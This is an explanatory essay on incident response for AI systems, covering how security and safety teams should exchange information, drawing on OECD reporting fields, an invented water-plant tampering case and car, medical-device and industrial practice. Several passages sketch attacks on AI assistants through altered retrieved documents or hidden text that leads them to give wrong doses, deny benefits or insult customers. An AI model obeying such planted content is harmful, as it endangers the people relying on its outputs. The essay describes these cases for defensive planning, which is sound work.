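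*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many of their points but rejects the blanket claim. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment, and that choosing between them takes skill. For instance, the assistant's developer could train it to distrust instructions in retrieved documents, which would help the film site, the hospital and the welfare office.

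This reply is right about where to put safeguards, but it doesn't settle where to assess harm. Better training might prevent a death at the hospital without helping an investigator find out whether the last attack caused one. The reply therefore doesn't refute Red Hat's claim, though it does mean that a developer can't use the importance of context as an excuse to leave customers to deal with the flaw.

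### Testing the word "only"

A stolen model is a better test of Red Hat's claim. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a model can guide someone with modest training through the hardest steps of making a biological weapon. The developer keeps the model internal, but an intruder copies its weights. The developer already knows that the theft could lead to many deaths, and it would be reckless to wait for the thief to deploy the model. But the thief hasn't used it yet, so there are no users, tools, permissions or checks to examine. Taken literally, Red Hat's sentence would mean that nobody can yet say anything about the harm.

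The developer's tests assume a person with a laboratory who wants to hurt people. This is a context, as a defender of "only" could point out, but it is a general assumption about the world that the developer can make before any particular deployment exists. If such assumptions count as "operational use", then almost any fact does, and the word "only" excludes nothing.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the two kinds of assessment "downstream" and "upstream" safety. Downstream safety is the traditional engineering approach of judging a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Upstream safety covers concerns that go beyond any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Red Hat's sentence describes downstream safety well, but the stolen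 model needs an upstream assessment.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues themselves make an upstream judgement shortly before the sentence containing "only", when they count the release of dangerous non-public information as a loss of confidentiality. People can use that test without knowing which application released the information.

Leaks of personal data are another counterexample. If an attacker extracts 5,000 therapy notes from an assistant, the patients lose their privacy whether the assistant was booking appointments or recommending films. How badly each patient suffers depends on their own circumstances, such as whether an abusive former partner gets hold of their address. Studying how the clinic uses the model won't reveal those circumstances.

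Products with a single purpose also weaken the claim, though less so. A flaw that lets a stranger control an insulin pump is obviously dangerous, because everyone knows what the pump is for. That purpose provides most of the context needed to judge the harm, and medical-device makers can consider it when they score such flaws.

### Harm that could happen and harm that did

The counterexamples mostly concern potential harm, the harm that could follow if someone exploits a weakness or uses what they have stolen. People can estimate this from tests, scores and scenarios, sometimes before anyone has deployed the model. To establish that harm occurred, an investigator has to find out what happened to particular people, institutions or places.

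Suppose the attacker at the hospital alters a guideline so that the assistant suggests double the usual dose of a blood thinner. The CVSS score of 9.2 reflects the possibility that patients die. The investigation then finds that the assistant suggested the wrong dose for 14 patients, pharmacists stopped 12 of the prescriptions, and one of the other two patients had a serious bleed. These findings don't change the score, because CVSS rates the vulnerability rather than the harm from a particular attack. But the patient's family needs them, and so does the hospital when it decides whom to examine next.

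Estimates can also be too low. The film site rated the flaw 5.7, or Medium, on the assumption that a bad recommendation wastes an evening. If the attacker uses the altered documents to steer a thirteen-year-old towards videos that encourage self-harm, the child could end up in hospital. The site could change its rating afterwards, but only if it learned what had happened.

Red Hat's claim is much easier to defend if it covers only harm that occurred. To "ascertain" harm is to find out for certain, and nobody can do that for a patient's bleeding by examining the assistant's code. Even in the case of the stolen weights, the developer would have to learn what the thief did with them before it could say whether anyone was hurt. The therapy notes show that the claim's relevant context must include the lives of the people affected as well as the use of the model.

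The distinction also affects when the teams should act. The hospital can switch off the assistant before anyone has checked a prescription, because patients could die. If it waited for proof of harm, more patients might get the wrong dose. A low estimate of potential harm can justify waiting until next week to fix the flaw, but not closing an incident in which someone has already exploited it.

### When the developer can't see the deployment

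The developer of the assistant may not know that a welfare office uses it to refuse applications. Sidhpurwala and colleagues write mainly about public models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer of such a model might never learn that a customer exists. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may see the requests if its contracts allow it, but a question about a drug dose doesn't show whether a pharmacist checks the answer.

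A model often reaches its users through other companies. The hospital, for example, may have bought its medication assistant from a software vendor that built it on the developer's model. FIRST describes a similar chain of suppliers for ordinary software and considers the last supplier before the customer best placed to assess urgency directly. Here, the vendor knows that the product suggests doses, but only the hospital knows about the pharmacist.

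Sidhpurwala and colleagues give model providers the primary responsibility for triage, the first assessment of a report, but by their own argument providers lack the information to judge external harm. The two positions are compatible if the provider assesses the flaw and someone else assesses the consequences. The provider can reproduce the attack, identify the affected versions and publish what Sidhpurwala and colleagues call a VEX statement, a notice of whether a model has a known vulnerability. The hospital can learn from such a notice that its model has the flaw, but not what the flaw could do to its patients.

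Model cards, in which developers describe a model and its possible uses, help only partly. A card might say that the assistant is designed to answer general questions. The welfare office may have bought it for that purpose and then let it decide cases during a staff shortage. Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge that even when a model has a declared scope, someone must still work out whether a reported flaw applies and what its impact is.

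A developer in this position can still give a conditional estimate. In the case of the altered documents, it could advise customers to treat the flaw as critical if the assistant's answers can affect medical treatment, income or housing without a person checking them. This would alert the welfare office, which might not recognize the danger from its CVSS score alone. The developer wouldn't need to know who its customers are, as long as the notice reaches them.

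The developer has to word its warning carefully. If it tells 2,000 customers that the flaw could kill someone, and only 30 of them use the assistant for anything consequential, the other 1,970 may take the next warning less seriously. If it sends only the score of 7.1, the hospital may schedule the fix for the following week. Either way, the developer can't tell from its own records whether the flaw has hurt anyone, so it depends on deployers to report what they find.

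## What information the teams need to exchange

When a hospital discovers a wrong dose, it has to report it to people who can't see its wards, and those people have to tell the hospital what went wrong with the AI assistant. The usual forms make this harder because security forms cover how the attacker got in, while safety forms cover who got hurt. A pharmacist or an engineer could fill in either form properly and still leave the other team with nothing to work on.

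### The two records

The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 fields for recording harm, selected from 88 in four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting it, supporting material, severity and the type of harm.

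A reporter can therefore leave out the date, the system's version and the people affected. This suits a public form, since someone who has wrongly lost their benefits won't know which model version was responsible. In a handover inside a company, though, the security team needs a date and a version before it can search the logs. Perset and colleagues let anyone who adopts the framework make more fields compulsory, and a company should do that for the date, the version and the people affected.

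There is less agreement about what the security record should contain. *Position*, a paper on the gaps in AI security reporting (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025), says there is little experience to draw on in setting a minimum. It suggests recording the exact model version, the origin of its data and components, the weakness the attacker exploited, the access the attacker needed, and any guardrails. The security column below combines these suggestions with the evidence that incident handlers normally collect.

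| Question | Security record | OECD harm record |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Attack path and exploited weakness | Description; whether the AI was, for example, a direct cause or a contributing factor |
| When? | First and last access; whether exploitation continues | Date of first known occurrence (optional) |
| Which system? | Exact version, components and their origin | Name, version, developer or deployer (optional) |
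| What changed? | Altered data, permissions and outputs, with logs | Any link to the training data or model (optional) |
| Who did it? | Accounts used and access needed | No field for attackers; a box for wrongful use (optional) |
| Who or what suffered? | Affected systems | Type and severity of harm; affected groups, deaths, injuries and losses (optional) |
| What is the system for? | Intended and actual use | Task, autonomy, industry, link to critical infrastructure (optional) |
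| What has anyone done about it? | Containment, state of the fix, versions still exposed | Prevention, mitigation, ceasing or remediation (optional) |
| Can it happen again? | Inputs and access needed to repeat the attack | Steps to reproduce (optional) |

Bieringer and colleagues object that none of the OECD's fields focuses on attackers or their ability to exploit a weakness. Someone who knew about an attack could still describe it in the fields for wrongful use or steps to reproduce. But there is no obvious place to record whether the attack is still going on, who else knows how to carry it out, or whether a fix exists. Without this information, it is hard to weigh the benefit of publicising a vulnerability against the risk of telling more attackers about it.

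They argue that existing security forms don't fit AI either. A CVE entry usually describes a particular bug in public software, which a developer can fix. Many weaknesses in AI are already well known and affect almost every model, so another report that models can be tricked adds little. It is more useful to know which weaknesses attackers are using and in what kind of system. Making a vision system confuse red and green matters much more in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples. The report has to describe the car for the people assessing the incident, and describe the attack in general terms for everyone else who runs a vision system.

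The cause may also remain uncertain. According to Bieringer and colleagues, finding a malicious sample in the training data may not prove that the attack affected the model. A security record therefore needs to allow "suspected" as an answer, or investigators will either leave the field blank or overstate what they know.

The OECD blog post on safety and security incidents proposes adding fields, such as a classification of the vulnerability, that apply only to security incidents. Alternatively, whoever runs the form could flag those incidents and handle them in a parallel process that keeps the common fields. The post's writers warn that requiring detailed attack documentation for every human rights or robotics incident would obscure the facts that matter in those cases. They also worked on the paper by Bieringer and colleagues, so the post applies that paper's argument to the OECD form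 and isn't independent support for it.

Within a company, the extra fields are probably the better choice, because a case that starts as an odd output can turn into an intrusion, and nobody should have to start a new form when it does. The post also calls for clear escalation paths from safety incident to security incident, because people often can't tell at first whether an incident reveals a vulnerability. A path from security to safety is just as necessary. If a security analyst finds an altered eligibility rule, somebody has to look for the people it affected.

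### From the first report to the first warning

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) is organized by the usual phases of incident response: preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and post-incident work. The security and safety teams need smaller steps because they depend on each other several times within a single phase.

| Step | Security gives safety | Safety gives security | What triggers the transfer |
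|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The report and any related alerts | The report and any similar complaints | Nobody can yet rule out an attack or outside harm |
| Triage | Suspected attack path, affected versions, rough time window, whether exploitation continues | What the output decides, who depends on it, what checks exist | Either team starts investigating |
| Joint harm assessment | Altered data and outputs, with times and logs | Observed harm, abnormal behaviour, dates that don't fit | The first usable list, then every change to it |
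| Containment | What it plans to switch off, and when | What this will do to the people who rely on it | Any planned change to a service in use |
| Notification | What a warning can reveal without helping attackers | Whom to warn and what they can do | Someone outside could reduce the harm by acting |
| Repair | The fix and the inputs that triggered the fault | Realistic test cases and their results | A fix is ready to test |
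| Closure | Evidence that access has ended and the fix works | Evidence that harm has stopped, and who still needs help | Either team wants to close its part |
| Reopening | A new exploit, version or permission | A new victim, symptom or use | A fact that contradicts the closed record |

The process for reporting incidents has to work for people who don't know what they have found. A practice scenario presented with In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) starts with a data scientist who discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes. (In-Q-Tel is a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies.) Microsoft warns on its security blog that companies that don't monitor their models' outputs may first hear of an incident from customers or social media. The data scientist and the customers are unlikely to know whether there has been an attack.

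Red Hat's idea of combining the fields from security and safety report forms is meant for cases where an exploited vulnerability causes harm. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that both kinds of report need the context in which someone found the problem, the steps to repeat it, and evidence of its impact. A combined form could also include where the reporter was using the system and whether the problem is still happening. If both teams can open the same record, a report sent to the wrong team first is delayed by a few minutes, but the right team can still see it.

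Their proposal could also lose important reports, because they expect a model's developer to close as invalid any safety report about a use outside the scope stated in the model card. Suppose the welfare office reports that its assistant has refused 1,200 people, and the developer replies that it never meant the model to decide benefit claims. The developer may be right about the scope, but those people are still without benefits, and other customers may be using the model in the same way. The developer can decline to call this a flaw in the model and still keep the harm record open.

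The categories on an incident form affect who gets called during triage. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation from Google's trust and safety team, separates cybersecurity incidents, such as malware, from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. Malware on a laptop fits the first group, but hidden instructions that make a shop's AI assistant abusive belong in both. Microsoft points out that staff will file unfamiliar harms under "other" if a company's only categories are confidentiality, integrity and availability. A form should let staff select both an intrusion and a harmful output for the same incident.

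The teams can begin the harm assessment with incomplete lists. At the hospital where the assistant doubled the dose of a blood thinner, the security team could send prescription numbers and times as soon as it had any. Hospital staff would then find out which patients received the drug. Their findings may reveal a mistake in the logs. If a patient started bleeding the day before the attack is thought to have begun, the security team needs to check whether the attack began earlier or the bleed had another cause.

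Microsoft recommends stopping ongoing harm first, then investigating while containment continues. Its customer guide, *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, sets a target of taking at least one containment action within 60 minutes that doesn't depend on finding the root cause. Acting quickly is right in most cases, but switching off a system can also hurt people, such as someone who needs the housing office's assistant on a freezing night.

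The teams can address this by deciding on a fallback before anything goes wrong. For each system, the safety team can write down what happens if the system stops, what should replace it, and how long the replacement will last. For the housing office, the replacement might be a telephone line that two caseworkers can staff until morning. An incident handler who can't reach anyone at 3 a.m. can then follow the plan. Without one, the handler has to choose between two harms without knowing how serious either is.

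The first warning may have to go out before the teams agree on the cause. For example, a warning to check every dose by hand until Friday is useful to a hospital even if nobody knows how the attacker got in. Legal deadlines for notifying authorities apply separately, and meeting them doesn't guarantee that patients have been told.

### Repairs that one test can't confirm

With ordinary software, an engineer can often repeat the input that caused a failure, change the code, and check that the failure has gone. Microsoft explains that this doesn't work reliably with AI because the same prompt may produce harmful output today and something different tomorrow. The cause may also be a combination of training data, retrieved documents and the user's words, so investigators may never find a single defect.

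Suppose hidden text makes a shop's AI assistant insult customers in 2% of conversations, and an engineer installs a fix that does nothing. A single test will still look clean 98% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that *n* in a row look clean is 0.98ⁿ. That chance is 36% after 50 tests, and it takes 149 tests to bring it below 5%.

Even 149 clean runs are evidence only about the conditions tested. An attacker can reword the hidden text, and real customers ask questions the engineer didn't think of. The security team should supply variations an attacker might try, and the safety team should supply ordinary conversations and specify which wrong answers would hurt someone. Both need to record how many runs they did and how many failed, because "tested, OK" could mean one run or a thousand.

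Microsoft divides the repair into stages. In the first hour, responders block known bad inputs, turn on filters or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they search for related cases and extend the protection to them, using automation where there are thousands. Changes to the model or its classifiers follow over days or weeks. Blocklists are useful in the first stage, but attackers find ways around them.

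Each stage ends with a watch period, during which people keep testing and monitoring the system under varied conditions. Microsoft wants explicit criteria for entering and leaving each stage and for ending the watch. It gives no figures on how often such fixes fail or how long a watch should last, so this is practical advice, not evidence that a particular period is enough. A system that gets ten questions a day will need a longer watch than one that gets ten thousand.

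### Closing a case

Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that vulnerabilities are static and hazards are dynamic. If so, the security team can close an issue once it has fixed the flaw, but the safety team has to keep checking whether society's view of the output has changed.

The paper's example of a flawed image model contradicts the first half of this claim. The flaw is not a vulnerability in an application that never generates images, but it becomes one if the application's owner later adds image generation, even if the model hasn't changed. Whether anyone can exploit a flaw depends on the rest of the system, so a new tool, a wider permission or an extra source of documents can also turn an existing flaw into a vulnerability.

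Some facts about harm never change. If a patient bled on Tuesday because of a wrong dose, later changes in social norms won't alter that, though investigators may learn more about the bleed and the patient's condition may change. Judgements about how serious a harm is can also change. An insult that a company dismissed as trivial in one country may turn out to be a serious threat to people in another.

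So each case needs two decisions to close it, one from each team. The security team can close its part once the attacker has lost access, every affected version has a fix or is out of service, and the watch period has met its criteria. The safety team can close its part once the harm has stopped and staff have traced the people affected, corrected what they can, and recorded whom they couldn't find. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest labels such as "affected", "fixed" and "under investigation" for tracking hazards. A single label would mislead here, because the housing assistant could be "fixed" while 300 families still had the wrong score.

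When one team reopens its part, it should tell the other team, but the other part shouldn't reopen automatically. If the hospital finds a fifteenth patient whose prescription falls within the known time window, the security team may have nothing new to do. A prescription outside that window could mean the attacker used another route.

### A tampered dosing model at a water plant

The following case is invented. A sewage treatment works disinfects its water with chlorine. Because chlorine kills fish, the works removes it with sodium bisulphite before releasing the water into a river. Every hour, an AI assistant reads the sensors, checks a dosing table and recommends how much bisulphite to add. An operator approves each dose.

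The water contains 2.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and it takes about 1.5 milligrams of bisulphite to neutralise each milligram, so the right dose is 3.0 milligrams per litre. An intruder edits the table to make the assistant recommend 2.4, which leaves 0.4 milligrams of chlorine in every litre. The assistant also draws on older manuals, so it makes the mistake only some of the time. The dose varies with the weather and the flow, so 2.4 doesn't look strange on its own.

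| Time | What happened | What the teams told each other |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 06:40 | The operator notices different doses at 05:00 and 06:00 for the same readings and fills in the shared form. | Both teams receive it, marked "cause unknown, water goes into river". |
| 06:48 | A security analyst finds that a contractor's account edited the table at 01:10 on Monday. | Security: probable tampering; we want to switch the assistant off now. |
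| 06:52 | The process engineer checks what the pump will do without the assistant. | Safety: it will keep the last dose, which is too low. Set it by hand first. |
| 06:58 | The operator sets 3.0 by hand. The analyst disconnects the assistant, blocks the account, and copies the table and logs. | Safety: we'll test the outflow for chlorine every half hour. |
| 07:45 | The analyst finishes a first search of the logs. | Security: 29 recommendations since the edit, four of them low. Times attached. |
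| 08:05 | The plant tells a fish farm downstream to close its water intake. | Security agrees to a warning that leaves out how the intruder got in. |
| 09:20 | An angling club sends a photograph of dead fish, taken at 10:30 on Sunday. | Safety: this is more than 14 hours before your first edit. |
| 10:15 | The analyst finds an earlier edit from 23:30 on Saturday, which the intruder reversed at 12:20 on Sunday. | Security: 13 more recommendations, two of them low. |
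| 14:00 | An ecologist has counted 140 dead fish. River samples contain no detectable chlorine. | Safety: the release appears to be over. We don't know about insects or fish eggs yet. |

Two of these messages changed what the other team did. If the analyst had switched off the assistant at 06:48, the pump would have gone on adding too little bisulphite until someone noticed. Without the angler's photograph, the security team might have restored Sunday afternoon's backup, believed the attack began on Monday, and never looked for the earlier visit.

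By Tuesday afternoon, the shared record looks like this:

| Field | Security team's entry | Safety team's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Someone used a contractor's password to edit the dosing table twice | Dose too low for the readings; sensors work properly |
| Time window | Saturday 23:30 to Sunday 12:20; Monday 01:10 to Tuesday 06:58 | First known dead fish at 10:30 on Sunday |
| System and use | Assistant, version 4.2, and the table it looks up | Hourly advice on removing chlorine; an operator approves each dose |
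| Extent | 42 recommendations during the two periods, six of them low | About 3,000 cubic metres of water released with chlorine in it |
| Harm | No sign that the intruder reached other systems | 140 dead fish; no losses reported by the fish farm |
| Does it continue? | Account blocked; assistant offline | No detectable chlorine in the river; delayed effects possible |
| Still unknown | How the intruder got the password | Damage to insects and fish eggs |
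| Next update | Wednesday 10:00, analyst | Friday 16:00, ecologist |

The safety team can use the security team's list of times to calculate how much chlorine reached the river. Six low doses ran for about an hour each, and the plant releases 500 cubic metres an hour. At 0.4 grams of chlorine per cubic metre, the total is roughly 1.2 kilograms. On the OECD form, the plant would choose "environmental" as a type of harm and could tick water supply and wastewater management as the infrastructure involved, but there is no dedicated field for the contractor's password.

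The analyst restores the table on an isolated copy of the assistant and has to decide how many test runs to do. The fault appeared in six of 42 recommendations, or one in seven. If the repair had changed nothing, the chance of 20 runs without the fault would be just under 5%. But a partial repair that cut the rate to 1% would pass the same 20 runs about 82% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs 1% of the time, the analyst needs 299 runs. The process engineer chooses sensor readings from dry days, storms and frosts, so that the runs cover more than Tuesday morning's conditions.

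After the tests, the assistant goes back into service, and the operator checks the chlorine by hand for a month. The security part of the case then closes. Two weeks later, a river survey finds far fewer young trout than usual below the outfall. The safety team reopens its part and tells the analyst, who confirms that the date fits the known attack and leaves the security part closed. If the vendor later replaces version 4.2, the analyst should run the tests again, even though the table hasn't changed.

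### Obstacles to sharing

Security teams often keep an unpatched flaw under embargo, so only a small group may know about it until an agreed date. According to the OECD post, the security community's rule is to discuss a vulnerability widely if attackers already know about it, and to lean towards secrecy if few people do. If an embargo excludes the whole safety team, nobody can assess the harm in the meantime. The group should include at least one named safety specialist for each affected use, who can send instructions such as "set the dose by hand" without explaining the flaw.

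Some AI flaws may never get a complete patch, so an embargo that waits for one could last indefinitely. Bieringer and colleagues propose that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which would give providers time to adapt their defences. Batches are too slow, however, for a hospital that is treating patients today. The embargo needs an end date that applies whether or not a patch exists, and an exception for warnings to people in danger.

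AI products often keep few logs and delete them early to protect users' privacy. Microsoft notes that this leaves investigators with less evidence of what someone saw or how an attacker manipulated the system. But if a company keeps everything, its security team may end up sending thousands of therapy notes to people who only need to know that a leak occurred. The company should decide before an incident what to log and how long to keep it. During an incident, the teams can often exchange case numbers instead of personal data. If a leak affects 14 hospital patients, for example, the hospital can use the case numbers to look them up itself, so the developer doesn't need their names.

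Lawyers may tell staff to write less down, because an opposing side could demand the record in court. In many countries, a company can keep its confidential communications with lawyers private, but may lose that protection by circulating them widely. The rules vary, so the company's lawyers need to agree on the shared record in advance. Keeping facts and legal opinions in separate documents generally helps. For example, the ecologist needs to see "The pump added 2.4 at 06:00", while "We probably breached our permit" can go to the lawyer alone.

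The safety team needs to know what the attacker could change, under what conditions and how often. It rarely needs a working attack, which is dangerous to share. If outsiders have to verify the flaw but the developer can't reveal its model, Bieringer and colleagues suggest demonstrating the same underlying weakness on an independent public model and having an independent body check that the demonstration is faithful. This depends on identifying the cause correctly, which they admit may be impossible. Teams should also limit how many disturbing outputs they share, because Microsoft reports that graphic or violent material has measurable psychological effects on responders. If a description and three samples are enough, a team shouldn't forward 500 examples.

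Even with a good form, the teams could receive too many alerts to process. An attack on an AI system can succeed through a single query, and Bieringer and colleagues expect this to produce far more incidents than procedures designed for rare, serious software flaws can handle. They want reports that computers can read and check automatically. The teams can also group incidents with the same cause and effect. If one piece of hidden text reaches a shop's assistant 3,000 times, they need one record with a count, and a new call only when the text affects another version, another group of people or another kind of output. A report that someone has been injured should always go to a person, because grouping could hide it among the repeats.

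A shared record can also stay incomplete because each team assumes the other is handling it. Bieringer and colleagues cite research in which people in organisations tended to assume that security was another team's responsibility, and they expect AI to make this worse because the technical causes of its problems are harder to identify. To prevent this, the last row of the water plant's record lists a named role for each team and the time of its next update. If no update on the fish eggs arrives by Friday at 16:00, the analyst knows to call the ecologist.

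## How car, medical-device and industrial safety teams work with security

Most software companies have never had a safety team. Sidhpurwala and colleagues name two exceptions, cars and medical devices, where safety work is well established and regulated. Chemical plants and other industrial sites have a similar tradition. Engineers in all three industries have had to plan for injuries caused by intruders as well as worn parts, so they have had to decide what their safety and security teams must do for each other.

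### Cars

Carmakers use ISO 26262 for functional safety, which means preventing injuries caused by faults in a car's electronics, and a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, for cybersecurity. According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), the 2018 revision of ISO 26262 added limited coverage of security by addressing the interface between the two fields.

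In the car industry, the link between safety and security teams is fairly loose. Ward (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a mailing-list post by an automotive engineer, explains that ISO 26262 requires companies to consider effective communication channels with related disciplines, such as cybersecurity. This requirement is part of the rules on safety culture. An informative annex, which companies don't have to follow, describes possible points of contact from the concept phase until after production starts. A company could therefore have a channel without having decided who contacts whom during an intrusion.

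ISO/SAE 21434 gives the teams something more specific to discuss. Engineers write damage scenarios, which describe what goes wrong when part of the car loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. They rate each scenario's impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as severe, major, moderate or negligible. Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020), in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, work through an example from the draft standard, a headlamp that switches on and off when it receives messages over the car's internal network:

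| Damage scenario | Possible attack | Safety | Operational | Financial and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlamp goes out during night driving | Forged message (loss of integrity) | Major | Major | Negligible |
| Headlamp won't switch on | Flood of messages (loss of availability) | Moderate | Major | Negligible |

The safety ratings must come from ISO 26262, so both teams use the same scale for injuries. "Moderate" means light or moderate injuries, "major" means severe injuries that people will probably survive, and "severe" includes deaths. The second scenario may have a lower rating because a driver can notice a dead headlamp before setting off.

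If a security researcher finds that a hacked navigation unit can send a forged "lamp off" message to the headlamp, the safety engineers probably already list "headlamp fails at night" as a hazard, because a loose wire could cause it. The finding adds a new cause, which may invalidate some of their earlier reasoning. Under ISO 26262, they consider how often a car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, how badly it could hurt people and whether the driver could keep control. A loose wire will often fail in daylight or on a straight road, but an attacker can wait for an unlit bend. The existing safeguards may not work either, because a headlamp designed to stay on when a broken wire stops messages from arriving would still turn off if it received a forged message that looked genuine.

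The security team then needs a safety engineer to tell it how much delay each part can tolerate. Making the headlamp check that every message is genuine takes time, and Dantas and colleagues give added delay as an example of how a countermeasure can undermine a safety assumption. A few milliseconds hardly matter for a headlamp but could matter for the brakes.

A safety case is the written argument that a vehicle is safe enough. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls a safety case that leaves out security "incomplete and unconvincing", and notes that security controls weaken as attackers gain skills and technology changes. A car can therefore become less safe even though nothing in it has changed, and the safety team may only find out if the security team tells them.

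### Medical devices

The US medical-device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asks manufacturers to decide whether the risk of patient harm from a vulnerability is controlled, meaning acceptably low, or uncontrolled. This recommendation is in *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA's non-binding guide for devices already on sale.

The manufacturer considers how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how badly this could hurt a patient, taking existing protections into account. It can use CVSS to help judge how easily the flaw could be exploited. To rate the harm, the FDA suggests five levels from ISO 14971, the standard for managing safety risks in medical devices. They run from "negligible" (inconvenience or temporary discomfort) to "catastrophic" (death). A flaw that changes a thermometer's reading may need a different response from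 one that changes the dose from an insulin pump.

The FDA wants manufacturers to decide whether the risk of patient harm is controlled, even when the evidence is unclear. In one of its examples, a wrong setting lets an outsider read patients' records in a database connected to a chemistry analyser. The security investigation finds that the outsider can't edit the records, so the manufacturer classes the risk as controlled. If the outsider could change a test result, a doctor might prescribe the wrong treatment, and the manufacturer would have to reassess that risk. The safety decision depends on whether the outsider can edit the records as well as read them, which a doctor would have no way of discovering.

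This test leaves out many of the harms that concern an AI safety team. The FDA's definition of patient harm excludes loss of confidential information, so a leak of 5,000 therapy notes would be a controlled risk. Manufacturers may have separate legal duties to protect that information.

The FDA advises manufacturers to fix uncontrolled risks as quickly as possible. It relaxes one of its reporting requirements if, among other conditions, a manufacturer tells customers about the problem and any interim protections within 30 days and distributes a fix within 60. An interim protection might be disconnecting the device from the hospital network, if the device can work safely offline. The FDA also advises that controls shouldn't add more risk to the device's safety and essential performance than the original vulnerability did, so someone has to assess the fix as carefully as the vulnerability.

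AAMI TIR57, a technical report from a US medical-device standards body, sets out a security risk process that follows the same steps as ISO 14971's safety process and connects the two. The safety process assesses any security risk that could injure someone and any security control that could affect safety. When a safety control could create a security weakness, that information goes to the security process. For example, letting any clinic reprogram a pacemaker without a password helps an unconscious patient far from home, but it could also let an attacker in the same room reprogram the device.

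The FDA still treats safety and security as connected. Under its February 2026 guidance for devices that aren't yet on sale, manufacturers should make cybersecurity part of their quality management system, including risk management, according to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a page by the consultancy Innolitics.

### The 2017 pacemaker update

In August 2017, the FDA approved new firmware, the software built into a device, for pacemakers made by Abbott, formerly St. Jude Medical. The FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes flaws that could let someone with commercially available equipment drain a pacemaker's battery or make it pace the heart incorrectly. The flaws affected about 465,000 implanted devices in the United States, and the FDA knew of no patients harmed by an attack. The agency classified the update as a recall but advised against removing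 the pacemakers.

Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. The pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute during the update. The FDA gave failure rates for the procedure based on the manufacturer's earlier firmware updates. The last column below shows how many failures to expect if all 465,000 patients had the update and the earlier rates held.

| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected number in 465,000 |
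|---|---|---|
| Old firmware reloads because the update was incomplete | 0.161% | 749 |
| Pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

If a successful attack would be about as bad as a complete failure, the update makes sense for a patient whose chance of being attacked is above 3 in 100,000. But nobody had a reliable estimate of that chance. According to *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, an attacker would need to be nearby and highly skilled. Someone had publicly demonstrated an attack, but the code wasn't public. These details are useful, but they don't give a probability to compare with 3 in 100,000.

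Doctors and regulators disagreed about whether patients should get the update. Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, an October 2017 article from The Wall Street Journal, quotes Steven Zweibel, a cardiologist whose hospital wasn't recommending it. He put a patient's chance of being hacked at "one-in-a-billion". If he was right, there was about a 1 in 2,000 chance that any of the 465,000 patients would be attacked, and the update was clearly the greater danger. The FDA's Suzanne Schwartz called the cybersecurity risk "unacceptable" and warned doctors against assuming that it was too low to justify the update. Zweibel's number was probably a figure of speech, and the risk could have risen quickly if someone had published working attack code.

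Abbott had set up a Cybersecurity Medical Advisory Board, which reviewed the risk of the update alongside the risk of an attack. According to CISA, the board recommended that doctors and patients decide together at the next regular appointment whether to install the update. For patients who depended on the pacemaker for their heartbeat, it advised doctors to consider doing the update somewhere with temporary pacing equipment. This made sensible use of doctors' knowledge of their patients, because the flaw's CVSS score was 7.5 for everybody but a failed update was much more dangerous for some patients than for others.

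The advice worked only if doctors and patients discussed the update. One cardiologist told the Journal that he would discuss it only with patients who asked. The final decision often fell to doctors, and Fox Business also reports that most of them had less experience judging cybersecurity risks than medical ones.

By October, the FDA had received at least 12 reports of malfunctions during the update, none of which mentioned serious harm. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients got the update at their next clinic visit and none suffered a pacing failure. This is encouraging, but at the earlier rate it would take about 100,000 updates to have a 95% chance of seeing even one complete failure. Saxon concludes in *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices* that pacemaker updates appear to carry no significant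 risk, based on later experience with software and firmware changes for hundreds of thousands of patients. So the doctors who refused the update may have been too cautious, although they couldn't have known this in 2017.

### Industrial plants

Many industrial plants have safety controllers, which shut equipment down if conditions such as pressure become dangerous. These are separate from the computers that run the plant. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and investigators then found the malware.

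An attack can disable a safety controller while the plant still appears to run normally. Nobody gets hurt until something else goes wrong, such as a valve sticking months later, so a lack of injuries is not enough to close the case. The security team can find out which controllers the intruder altered and when. The safety team then has to work out which dangers the plant was unprotected against during that time, and whether it can run safely before someone has checked every controller.

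IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report on combining safety and security in industrial automation, gives three guiding principles. Security should protect safety measures from interference, safety measures shouldn't weaken security, and the two sets of measures should be compatible. Safety engineers can assume in their analysis that the equipment is in a protected environment, which the security engineers have to provide. An intrusion breaks that assumption, so the safety team has a reason to reopen its analysis even if no equipment has failed.

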